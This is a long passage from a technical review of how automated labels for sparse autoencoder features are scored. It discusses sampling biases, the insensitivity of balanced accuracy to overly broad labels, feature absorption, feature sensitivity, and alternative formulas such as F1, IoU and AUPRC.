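Chen found no sign that either of the two main language model scorers relied on the number of marks. One of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, accepted activating examples 24 percentage points less often when the central token was unmarked. It may have used the position of the marks, or such examples may be harder. When Chen gave the negatives the same pattern of marks as the activating examples, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499, while Llama 3.1 70B's score changed by only 0.001.

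The extra marks could also make the test easier for broad labels, since every mark must fit the label before the scorer wrongly accepts a negative. Llama's unchanged score suggests that this made little difference on average. The fuzzing formula also predicts little difference, unless many labels fit a very large share of all tokens. Even with two marks, the scorer would wrongly accept only one negative in a hundred for the label "punctuation".

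### What a topic label can earn in simulation

Top-and-random sampling causes a related problem in simulation. For 400 neurons from the 2023 study by Bills and colleagues, Chen predicted an activation of 1 on every token of the five strongest passages and 0 on every token of the others. These predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4, which had the labels and predicted each token separately. Chen's rule used the order of the passages in the published files, which GPT-4 did not see.

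A broad topic label could lead to the same predictions as the rule. If the five strongest passages are all about science and the random ones are not, a scorer given the label "text about science" could predict activity throughout the first five and nowhere else. The correlation would be the same as the rule's, even though the label doesn't specify which words activate the neuron.

Chen separates the credit for telling passages apart from the credit for finding the right tokens inside them:

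r = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂

Here r_w is the correlation between true and predicted activations after subtracting each passage's average, and r_b is the correlation between the true and predicted passage averages, weighted by passage length. The squares of η and η̂ are the shares of variance in the true and predicted activations that lie between passages. If the scorer predicts the same value throughout each passage, the first term is zero and η̂ is 1, so the score cannot exceed η. For the 400 neurons, η averaged 0.288, well above GPT-4's score.

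As Chen notes, a label that names the right kind of text deserves some credit for telling passages apart. But a single correlation doesn't show how much of the score came from doing that. Reporting r_w separately would expose a topic label that gives no information about individual tokens, though it would expose "punctuation" less readily because that label does pick out particular tokens within a passage.

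### Testing whether the label matters

A more direct check is to give the scorer the wrong label, which Chen did in simulation, using new passages designed to avoid the position clues. Each of 49 GPT-2 features was tested on five activating passages and five random ones, nearly all of them 64 tokens long, with the strongest token at a random position. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Its correlation averaged 0.331 when it was given the real labels and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled between features. The real label scored higher than the shuffled one for 46 of the 49 features. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 with real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

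Labels carry information that scorers can use. About 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 came from finding the right tokens within passages, so these labels conveyed more than a topic.

Chen proposes that researchers report every score beside the best score that any rule gets on the same items without the label. A score would count as evidence about the label only if it met two conditions:

score with the real label > best score without a label

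score with a shuffled label ≤ best score without a label

Chen also recommends cutting passages at random positions and giving negatives the same pattern of marks as activating examples.

A broad label can meet both conditions. Once the marks match, rules that read only the marks score at chance. On the comma feature, "punctuation" would easily beat those rules, and a shuffled label about court cases would not. Meeting the conditions shows that the score depends on the label. That is necessary for the score to measure breadth, but it isn't enough, because a label a thousand times too broad still covers the right tokens.

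Chen criticizes the level of the scores, and says the paper does not show that published rankings of features and SAEs are wrong. Jev ranked the 49 features similarly on Neuronpedia's passages and on the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Chen also ran a test, specified in advance, for harm to the rankings and found none. This is only weak evidence that the rankings are sound, because Chen could not establish that the test would detect real harm. A position clue that Chen planted in the data raised the scores but hardly changed the ranking, so there was little harm for the test to detect.

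### Random networks and random features

Two other groups kept the usual tests but changed the source of the features. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Some copies were the models before any training. In others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, sometimes keeping the original token representations. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so that the same word produced a different input each time it appeared.

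Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored labels for 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks overlapped at most layers, while scores for the noise control were near chance. The gap between trained and random scores was wider in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score alone does not show that an SAE has found anything the network learned.

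Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, and found that features of random networks tended to respond to one token or a few. A random network still produces similar activations each time it processes the same word, so an SAE can find a feature for "papers" or "trainers" even though the network hasn't been trained. In trained networks, features in later layers covered a wider range of tokens, and some of these also had high scores.

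In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network, Gemma-2-2B, and instead restricted what the SAE could learn. In one version, they fixed the features' directions at random values. In a "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point. In a third version, they fixed the weights that determine which text activates each feature, and trained only the activation thresholds and the directions.

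GPT-4o-mini labeled 200 sampled features from each version, using up to 15 of the passages that activated each feature most strongly. Another GPT-4o-mini call then judged 50 activating and 50 random passages against each label, as in detection. With one common SAE design, the fully trained version scored 0.90 on average and the soft-frozen version 0.88. The third version did much worse, with only about 30 percent of its features scoring above 0.7.

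The soft-frozen SAE is less random than its name suggests, because training could still adjust which text activated each feature, and the labels describe that text. When Paulo and colleagues scored an SAE with no training, its median score was 0.54 on detection and 0.55 on fuzzing, close to the 0.51 for random labels. The tests can therefore identify features with no clear pattern, but they don't show whether a clear pattern reflects something the network or the SAE has learned. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a judgement on SAEs.

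Neither study measured precision, so we can't tell from them how many of the high-scoring labels were broad. A label for a single-word feature in a random network may be exactly right and deserve its high score. But simple features can also get very broad labels. Heap and colleagues print a feature from an untrained network whose strongest examples all contain "Fest", as in "Comic Fest". Its label covers words and fragments that usually begin or end names or foreign words. An average score doesn't separate labels like this from accurate ones.

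## Narrow labels, broad labels and what each misses

When an explainer widens a label to fit more texts, and it still fits all the earlier ones, recall cannot fall because the label still fits every activating example it did before. Specificity cannot rise, because the label also still fits every non-activating example it wrongly accepted. A tester who looked only at recall would therefore choose the label "any text", and one who looked only at specificity would choose a label that fits nothing.

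Balanced accuracy uses both measures, but it sets a low bar for widening. If the added texts contain a share *a* of the activating examples and a share *b* of the negatives, the score changes by (*a* − *b*)/2. With random negatives, this is an expected gain whenever

share of added texts on which the feature is active > firing rate

For a feature that is active on one passage in 1,000, broadening the label raises the label's score even if the feature is active on only one in 500 of the added passages and the label is wrong about the other 499.

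### Labels from strong examples and from the whole range

The breadth of a label depends heavily on which activating examples the explainer is given. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows a feature whose strongest activations relate to nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones seem to relate to international conflict in general. Another feature is most active on the Space Shuttle, but its weaker activations include the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise and a "shuttle" unrelated to space. An explainer given only the strongest passages for the first feature would probably write "nuclear weapons", which leaves out the weaker activations. "International conflict" would cover more of those, but also much war reporting on which the feature may be inactive.

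Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the 40 examples given to the explainer, using more than 500 features. The table gives median scores on their usual test sets, which include both weak and strong activations. The embedding test uses a small model to measure how similar each passage is to the label, and scores how well that similarity separates activating passages from negatives.

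| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activating examples | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Examples from each level of strength | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Labels written from the strongest examples had higher specificity and lower recall. As activations became weaker, recall fell for all three kinds of label, but it fell faster for those written from the strongest examples. Scoring labels only on the strongest passages would not have revealed this difference.

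The differences between medians are small compared with the differences between features. With examples from each level, the middle half of the fuzzing scores ran from 0.69 to 0.87. The small advantage of wide sampling also depends on the test, which gives weak activations as much weight as strong ones and uses negatives that rarely reveal when a label is too broad. Someone who only wants to know what activates a feature strongly might reasonably prefer the narrower label.

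*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* draws its examples from several levels of activation and from documents where the feature is inactive. This gives the explainer some evidence of what the label should exclude. But the explainer gets only ten documents per feature, so they are unlikely to include an inactive one that closely resembles the active ones.

### The buffer and food features

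Paulo and colleagues describe two features of Gemma 2 9B for which the choice of examples had opposite effects.

| Feature | Label from the strongest examples | Label from the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer | 0.80 fuzzing, 0.74 detection | 0.95 fuzzing, 0.93 detection |
| Food | 0.89 fuzzing, 0.89 detection | 0.57 fuzzing, 0.54 detection |

The explainer used the buffer feature's strongest examples to write a label about "the concept of a buffer", meaning something that separates or protects, as in chemistry or data processing. Its label from the whole range of examples described separation in space or time ("buffers, zones, or cushions") and also covered "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television heroine.

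If the test used equal numbers of activating passages and negatives, as in the main experiments, recall and specificity add up to twice the detection score. For the narrow label, that sum is 1.48. Few random passages mention buffers, so the label's specificity was probably close to 1. Its recall was then only about 0.48, so it apparently missed about half the passages that activate the feature. The wide label's sum is 1.86, so its recall was at least 0.86.

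The wide label may still be too broad. Its examples suggest that the feature responds to the letters "buff". If so, "zones" and "cushions" would fit the label without activating the feature. Random negatives rarely contain either word, so the test could hardly distinguish this label from "words beginning with *buff*".

For the food feature, the strongest examples led to a label about food and events involving food, often with leftovers. Examples from the whole range led to a label about tokens that "often precede or succeed prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity". Almost every English sentence contains such tokens, so this second label scored only slightly above the 0.51 that random labels get.

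Paulo and colleagues suggest that the wider sample can hide a pattern that is clearer in the strongest examples. The food pattern must still have been in that sample, because the food label's detection score of 0.89 means that its recall was at least 0.78 on passages from all levels of strength. A random sample of 40 activating examples would therefore contain about 31 that a scorer could recognise as being about food. The explainer described the grammar around the marked tokens instead of the subject of the passages, so it produced a different label, not simply a wider version of the first.

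Neither way of sampling works for every feature. A tester could have the explainer write a label from each sample and keep the higher-scoring label. This would have picked the better label in both cases. With random negatives, however, it would usually favour the broader label unless that label was as uninformative as the one about prepositions.

### Features that really are broad

A broad label can be correct when the feature is broad. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies features that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens and argues that they are real features. If a feature is active on a tenth of all tokens, a label that fits a fifth of all tokens, including every active one, has a precision of 0.5. An equally broad label had a precision of 0.005 for the rare feature in the earlier calculation.

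A few frequently active features can account for a large share of an SAE's total activation. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured how much of the total activation on each input comes from an SAE's ten most frequently active features. The median share was 7.8 percent across SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 features, and in some SAEs the share was more than 30 percent. They also found that the features with the largest share of total activation were harder to interpret than the rest. A broad label on one of these features may be accurate, or it may mean that the explainer found no clear pattern.

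The right breadth for a label also depends on the size of the SAE. A feature in a small SAE often corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger SAE, which researchers call feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". The label "starts with L" would be right for a single feature that covered both, but it is too broad for either one.

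People also write labels that are broader than the features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) found only 235 different labels among those that human annotators had written for 722 features. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 features. Some of these features are in different layers and could each respond to all plural nouns. Within a single layer, shared labels suggest either that the features duplicate each other or that the label omits what distinguishes them. Some annotators added qualifiers such as "except", which a pipeline would lose if it kept only the main phrase.

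### Features with several meanings

Some features respond to several unrelated things. Zhang and Wang imagine one that is active only on mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles. The accurate label lists both. But an explainer that is not allowed to list alternatives might look for what the examples have in common and write "names of people and places".

The abstract label has a recall of 1 and very low precision. If the two names are equally common, "Socrates" alone has a recall of 0.5, perfect precision and a balanced accuracy of 0.75. The abstract label has a higher balanced accuracy if it fits fewer than half of the negatives. But a reader would learn less from the abstract label, since it includes neither of the names that activate the feature.

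Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, write several labels for each feature. Their method, PRISM, has three steps:

1. It collects 1,000 passages from the top one percent of the feature's activations.
2. It sorts them into five clusters by similarity of meaning.
3. A language model writes a label for each cluster from its 20 strongest passages.

If PRISM's five labels for a feature are similar, the feature probably has one meaning. If they differ, a single label would have to either list the different meanings or be abstract enough to cover them all. PRISM gave one GPT-2 XL neuron labels about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles, although OpenAI had marked that neuron as possibly having a single meaning.

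To score a label, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write text that fitted it, then measured how well the neuron's activation separated this text from ordinary text. A score of 0.5 is chance. For GPT-2 XL, the best of each neuron's five labels averaged 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the single labels from Bills and colleagues' 2023 study. However, choosing the best of five raises the score even when the labels are random. The best of five labels taken at random from other neurons averaged 0.65. The average over all five real labels was also 0.65, about the same as for the single labels.

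The gap between 0.85 and 0.65 is good evidence that at least one label in each set describes something real. It doesn't show that the five labels together cover everything the neuron responds to, because the test scores each label separately. PRISM did much worse on SAE features, where its best labels averaged 0.57 for GPT-2 small and 0.54 for Gemma. A competing method that writes one label per feature averaged 0.57 and 0.58.

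PRISM always uses five clusters, so a feature with a single meaning can get several nearly identical labels, as happened with a neuron that responds to units of time. It also uses only the top one percent of activations, so it can miss a meaning that activates the feature weakly.

### Feature absorption

A label can also have low precision because the feature is inactive on texts that it would be expected to cover. One cause is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues named and explained. Suppose an SAE has a feature for mathematics and another for algebra. All algebra is mathematics, so on a passage about algebra the model's activations contain both directions, **m** for mathematics and **a** for algebra. The SAE can rebuild their sum in two ways:

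two active features: 1·**m** + 1·**a**

one active feature: 1·(**m** + **a**)

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can represent a passage about algebra exactly in two ways: with a mathematics feature and an algebra feature, or with a single algebra feature that includes the mathematics direction. SAE training penalises activity, so it favours the second. The algebra feature absorbs the mathematics direction, and the mathematics feature stays inactive on algebra. The label "mathematics" still fits every passage about algebra, so a scorer counts each of them as a false positive.

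Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on artificial data with four known features, one active on 25 percent of inputs and the others on 5 percent each. When the four were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one of the rarer features could be active only alongside the common one, the SAE's version of the common feature switched off whenever the rarer one was active, so it was active on 20 percent of inputs instead of 25. A label that described the original common feature perfectly would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.8 when scored against the SAE's version.

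The same pattern appears in Gemma-2-2B, where one feature is active on most tokens that start with "S" but not on "short", where a separate feature for "short" is active instead. Setting this second feature to zero had a much larger effect on how well the model could identify the first letter than setting any other feature to zero. It made little difference once the part of the feature's direction that represents "starts with S" had been removed, which suggests that this part carried the information about the letter.

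Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, and it was more common in SAEs with more features or with fewer features active at a time. The measure probably understates absorption, since it counts only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly takes over.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides evidence that doesn't depend on labels. It trains SAEs on artificial activations made from known features, then checks how well the learned features detect the known ones. The best SAE design reached an F1 of about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained on the same activations averaged 0.974. The activations therefore contained information that the SAE features did not fully capture.

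### Measuring feature sensitivity

On real text, it is harder to separate the feature's gaps from the label's mistakes. Turner, Jermyn and Batson tried to do this in a 2024 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability research site. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of text for their relevance to concepts such as brain science and transit infrastructure. The features that Templeton and colleagues had associated with these concepts were inactive on most of the relevant snippets. One snippet about nerve fibres in the central nervous system got the top rating for brain science, but the brain science feature was inactive on every token.

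Other features were often active on the snippets that these missed, such as one that responded close to the word "brain". The original feature may cover only part of brain science, which would make the label too broad. But it could also be a brain science feature with gaps, and it is hard to tell which from a test that starts from the label.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid the problem by leaving the label out of the prompt. They give GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating examples of a feature, with the active tokens marked, and ask for similar texts. Feature sensitivity is the share of ten new texts that activate the feature. In early trials, adding an automatically generated label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, which they attribute to labels sometimes being "overly general and imprecise".

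The first SAE tested had about a million features and was trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of its 2,061 testable features, 1,347 had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Among these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Ten texts give only a rough estimate of each feature's sensitivity, but chance can't explain so many low results. If all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 0.9 and the texts were independent, only about two would be expected to score 0.5 or below.

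Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. It also fell as the number of features grew in all seven SAE designs tested.

Low sensitivity could simply mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote unsuitable texts. To check, Tian and colleagues showed annotators 62 texts that had failed to activate features with high interpretability scores, mixed with control texts, without telling them which were which. The annotators rated 79 percent of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the feature's activating examples, compared with 83 percent of texts that did activate the feature. They rated only one failed text "unrelated".

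These results apply mainly to fairly common and simple features. Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 activating examples in two million tokens and features that often became inactive when the examples were shortened. The second rule removed 79 percent of the remaining features in the largest SAEs.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured sensitivity by paraphrasing texts and checking which features stayed active. It used SAEs that keep only the *k* highest-scoring features on each token. For features active between 0.5 and 5 percent of the time, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 when *k* rose from 32 to 128. A small change in wording easily displaced features that only just made the top *k*. Features closest to the cutoff became inactive 94 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for those furthest above it.

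The two studies disagree about what reduces sensitivity. Tian and colleagues found that it fell as SAEs grew and rose when more features were active at once. Huang, Jiang and colleagues found that size had little effect and that sensitivity fell when more features were active. The studies used different SAEs and also tested sensitivity differently. Tian and colleagues asked for new texts that kept whatever the examples shared, whereas Huang, Jiang and colleagues used paraphrases, which may remove the word that a feature responds to. As Huang, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, a feature that tracks wording should become inactive when the wording changes.

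### Telling a bad label from a bad feature

Comparing a label's precision with the feature's sensitivity can show whether a better label would help. If a feature is active on 30 percent of texts that fit its label but on 90 percent of new texts modelled on its examples, the label is too broad. If it is active on about 30 percent of both, a better description of the examples probably won't help much.

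By this standard, the labels would have to cause most of the very low precision among the features that Tian and colleagues tested. Those features had an average sensitivity of 0.86, so a label could reach a precision of about 0.86 on similar text. The label "text about science", in the earlier example, had a precision of 0.02.

A feature with low sensitivity may still have a better label, because it may depend on something that neither the text generator nor the annotators noticed. Tian and colleagues found that new texts were less likely to activate a feature when the important word came near the beginning. This may explain three of the eight features that had zero sensitivity but high interpretability scores. A label that mentioned the need for earlier text might describe those three accurately.

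The texts on which a feature is inactive can provide another clue. *SAGE* (2025) discusses a feature that Neuronpedia labelled as English negative contractions with "n't". Tests showed that the feature is inactive on all of these except "can't", so a narrower label fixes the problem. The "starts with S" feature, by contrast, is active on most of the words its label covers and inactive on exceptions such as "short".

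To confirm absorption in a case like that, a researcher needs to find the other feature that has taken over. Chanin and colleagues' test does this by setting features to zero. The test stops working in the later layers of Gemma-2-2B because the model has already moved the first-letter information to another token. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a newer version from SAEBench that works across layers. This version looks for another active feature whose direction closely matches the missing concept and measures how much that feature contributes to the concept.

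An explainer could add the exceptions to the label, as in "words that start with S, except *short*". This would raise precision, but the list could become long, and a reader still wouldn't learn from it that the "short" feature also encodes that the word starts with S.

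## Scoring formulas that penalise breadth

Balanced accuracy hardly changes when the label for a rare feature becomes broader, as the "text about science" example showed. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) looked for formulas whose scores do change. They wrote 19 published evaluation methods in a common form so they could compare 18 formulas while keeping everything else the same.

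In this form, a test needs two lists of numbers covering the same dataset. One list gives a unit's activation on each input, where a unit can be a neuron, an SAE feature or any other single number the network computes. The other list records whether the label fits each input. The score is some function M of the two lists:

score = M(activations, label fits)

Evaluation methods differ in the scoring formula M, the person or model that judges whether the label fits, whether they compare tokens or whole inputs, and the dataset. Many formulas need yes-or-no activations, so Oikarinen and colleagues count only a unit's highest activations as active, using a fixed share such as the top 5 percent.

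In many studies, people look at a unit's strongest examples and judge whether the label fits them. This measures only recall, because the calculation leaves out inputs that don't activate the unit.

### The pet example

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with six pictures, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron is active on the three pictures of pets and inactive on the rest. They score four possible labels with recall, precision and intersection over union (IoU). IoU takes all the inputs where the neuron is active or the label fits, and gives the share where both are true:

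IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" and "pet" both have perfect recall, and "dog" and "cat" both have perfect precision. Only IoU ranks "pet" above the other three labels.

### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests that they could run on real units:

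1. Start with a unit and the label that describes it best, and calculate the score.
2. For the Missing Labels Test, pick half of the inputs that fit the label at random and mark them as not fitting. This imitates a label that is too narrow.
3. For the Extra Labels Test, mark randomly chosen other inputs as fitting until the label fits twice as many inputs as before. This imitates a label that is too broad.
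4. Recalculate the score on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula passes for that unit if the score has dropped by more than 0.001.

They ran both tests on image and language models, using neurons from hidden and final layers as well as simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. They also simulated units that match their labels perfectly. To pass overall, a formula had to succeed more than 90 percent of the time in every test. The table shows the results for real units.

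| Formula | Missing Labels Test | Extra Labels Test |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.66% | 0.00% |
| Precision | 45.73% | 99.81% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.65% | 53.67% |
| AUROC | 94.96% | 59.18% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 87.83% | 60.26% |
| Correlation, uniform sampling | 99.41% | 99.92% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.45% | 99.26% |
| AUPRC | 95.61% | 99.46% |
| F1 | 93.68% | 99.82% |
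| IoU | 93.62% | 99.81% |

Cosine similarity is correlation without subtracting the averages first. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Of the 18 formulas, only the last five in the table clearly passed both tests.

A real broad label adds related inputs, not random ones. To check whether this matters, Oikarinen and colleagues took 1,000 neurons from an image classifier, each standing for one category, and replaced each label with the next broader category in WordNet, a database of word meanings. F1 and IoU still passed the test for 99.8 percent of the neurons. Balanced accuracy passed for 65 percent, compared with none when the extra inputs were random. The difference may arise because the next broader category can be many times larger than the original.

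Oikarinen and colleagues point out that these tests are minimum requirements. A formula that fails should not be used alone, but passing only shows that a formula can tell a correct label from a much worse one. The tests also assume that the list of inputs that fit the label is correct, so they don't account for the scorer's mistakes.

### Why rare features cause the failures

Suppose a label matches a feature perfectly and the feature has firing rate π. Doubling the number of inputs that the label fits adds one false positive for every active input. Recall stays at 1 and precision drops to 0.5, whatever the firing rate. The false-positive rate rises only to π/(1 − π), because the new errors are spread over all the inactive inputs. The scores therefore fall as follows:

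balanced accuracy: by π / (2(1 − π))

F1: by 1/3

IoU: by 1/2

The simulations by Oikarinen and colleagues are consistent with these formulas. The table gives the drop in each score, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the label becomes twice as broad.

| Firing rate | Balanced accuracy | Correlation, top-and-random | Correlation, uniform | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.056 | 0.029 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
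| 1% | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.148 | 0.333 |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.147 | 0.334 |

Balanced accuracy fails the test for features active on fewer than about one input in 500, which includes most SAE features. The exact cut-off depends on the 0.001 threshold, but the formula would still fail for rare enough features at any other threshold.

The pet example shows the same effect if we add 994 pictures of landscapes. "Animal" still has an IoU of 0.5, but its balanced accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.9985. "Dog", which misses one of the three pets, has a balanced accuracy of 0.83.

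Top-and-random sampling fails for a different reason. In this version of the test, Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 inputs from the unit's strongest 0.2 percent and 25 random ones. The extra labels can lower the score only if at least one of them falls on a random input. The chance of that is about:

1 − (1 − π)²⁵

This comes to 93 percent when the firing rate is 10 percent, 22 percent when it is 1 percent, and 2.5 percent when it is 0.1 percent. In the simulations, the score dropped in 92.8, 22.6 and 2.7 percent of runs respectively, so sampling explains nearly all of the failure. Oikarinen and colleagues think sampling also explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for neuron labels with high simulation scores.

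Even the formulas that pass lose this advantage on an evenly mixed test set. If a feature fires 0.1 percent of the time, making a perfect label twice as broad lowers F1 on such a set by only about 0.0005.

### Units with known meanings

Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the formulas on units whose meaning is known, such as the final-layer neurons of an image classifier, each of which stands for one category. They used each formula to score every pairing of a unit with a label from a list, then measured how consistently the correct pairs scored above the incorrect ones. A perfect formula would get 1 on this measure and a random one about 0.

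| Formula | Average result |
|---|---|
| Correlation, uniform sampling | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.867 |
| AUPRC | 0.841 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.814 |
| Precision | 0.804 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.798 |
| Recall | 0.672 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 0.661 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.085 |

Correlation did best, probably because it uses the strength of each activation, whereas F1 and IoU need a cut-off that may not suit every unit. Spearman correlation did worst because it depends mostly on the ranking of the many inputs that neither activate the unit nor fit the label.

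Balanced accuracy did almost as well as F1 here, even though it failed the Extra Labels Test. Most of the incorrect pairs probably join a unit to an unrelated label, which almost any formula can reject. The results therefore measure how well a formula finds the right label in a long list more than how well it tells "pet" from "animal". Oikarinen and colleagues also warn that hidden units may behave differently from final-layer neurons.

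Cosine similarity can also change sharply when a constant is added to every activation. In one model, adding 1 lowered it from about 0.9 to below 0.05 but didn't change the other formulas' results. This matters less for SAE features, which are zero on most text, but correlation avoids the problem altogether.

### Combining precision and recall

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. The more general F-beta lets the tester choose the balance:

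F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1 this is F1. Values below 1 favour precision, so they penalise broad labels more heavily, and values above 1 favour recall. IoU is closely related to F1:

F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU)

The two always rank labels in the same order, so a tester gains nothing by reporting both.

AUPRC is useful when the scorer gives a degree of confidence instead of a plain yes or no. The tester starts with a strict threshold, counts only the texts above it as fitting, and calculates precision and recall. Lowering the threshold step by step gives a series of precisions P₁, P₂, … and recalls R₁, R₂, …, which combine as:

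AUPRC = (R₁ − 0) × P₁ + (R₂ − R₁) × P₂ + …

The formula weights each gain in recall by the precision at that point. A broad label scores poorly if the scorer's confidence is as high for inactive texts as for active ones.

Comparing two labels for a feature that is active on one text in 1,000 shows how the formulas differ. The broad label, such as "text about science", has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.02. The narrow label has a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 1.

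| Formula | Broad label | Narrow label |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.975 | 0.75 |
| F2 (favours recall) | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| F1 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| F0.5 (favours precision) | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| IoU | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| AUPRC | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.14 | 0.71 |

Balanced accuracy is the only formula here that scores the broad label above the narrow one. F-beta would do so only if β were above 7. The choice between F0.5, F1 and F2 therefore matters little for a label this broad, but it can change the ranking in closer cases. For example, a label with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 has the same F1 as the narrow label, 0.67, but it scores lower than the narrow label on F0.5 and higher on F2.

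A researcher who wants to find every text that might involve a feature could reasonably prefer the broader label. For someone who wants to know what it means when the feature is active, recall (the share of texts activating the feature that the label describes) is more useful than precision. But scoring by recall alone would still favour a label that fits every text.

### How many negatives precision needs

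All of these formulas need a good estimate of the false-positive rate in ordinary text, which is difficult to get for a rare feature. Suppose a tester checks 100 random negatives and the label fits none of them. The true false-positive rate F could still be well above zero. The usual 95 percent upper limit for n negatives is the value of F at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

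(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so F ≈ 3/n

For 100 negatives, the limit is about 3 percent. If the feature is active on one text in 1,000 and recall is 1, precision could then be as low as:

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.03) ≈ 0.03

So a label with a perfect test result could still be wrong about 97 percent of the texts it fits.

To show that precision is at least p, the tester needs a clean result on about this many random negatives:

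n ≈ 3p / ((1 − p) × π × recall)

This comes to about 3,000 negatives for a precision of 0.5 and about 27,000 for a precision of 0.9. A feature that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many. Even a good label may fail such a strict test, since a label with a true precision of 0.9 has a 28 percent chance of producing at least one false positive among 3,000 negatives. The tester would then need more negatives.

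Oikarinen and colleagues suggest reducing the cost of testing by including extra active texts and correcting for them afterwards. If a feature is active on one in 1,000 ordinary texts, a test with 100 active texts and 100 random negatives has to count each negative 999 times. A single false positive then also counts 999 times, which cuts the estimated precision from 1 to 0.09, while balanced accuracy drops only to 0.995. The tester therefore still needs many negatives, even though the correction removes the bias.

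The scorer's mistakes also limit measured precision. Suppose a label for the same feature is exactly right, but the scorer wrongly accepts 1 percent of inactive texts. Measured precision would be about 0.09, no matter how many negatives the tester used. It would reach 0.5 only if the scorer wrongly accepted no more than one inactive text in 1,000.

Current evidence suggests that scorers are not that reliable. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) had several models rate how clearly a text expresses a label, and compared their ratings with GPT-4o's. On about 243,000 ratings where GPT-4o found no sign of the label, GPT-4o mini agreed 93.4 percent of the time and Llama 3.3 70B agreed 88.7 percent. Some of the disagreements may be GPT-4o's mistakes, and others are ratings of "partially expressed", so these figures don't translate directly into false-positive rates. Newer models may also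 do better. But both disagreement rates are dozens of times higher than one in 1,000.

A scorer that wrongly accepts 1 percent of negative texts would accept about 30 out of 3,000, and a stronger model or a person could recheck those 30. This is practical for a few important features but not for millions. Near-miss negatives make it possible to find false positives with less work.

### Patterns that need no scorer

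Neuron to Graph's token patterns avoid both problems, because a program can search a large corpus for them without calling a model on each text and will apply them exactly as written.

Researchers at OpenAI also used the patterns to predict the strength of each activation. They fed these predictions back into GPT-2 in place of its real activations and measured how much worse it became at predicting the next token. False positives and missed activations both make GPT-2's predictions worse, so the test accounts for precision and recall without a weight such as β. Recall also counts for more when a feature is active often. But the test evaluates a whole SAE rather than a single label, and it works only for labels that a program can turn into activations with little compute.

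### FADE's separate measures

Puri and colleagues keep English labels but report four measures instead of one:

- **Clarity** asks a language model to write texts that fit the label, then compares the feature's activations on them with its activations on random natural texts.
- **Responsiveness** makes the same comparison between natural texts that a model rates as clearly expressing the label and those it rates as not expressing it.
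- **Purity** uses the same rated texts to check whether the strongest activations occur on texts that express the label.
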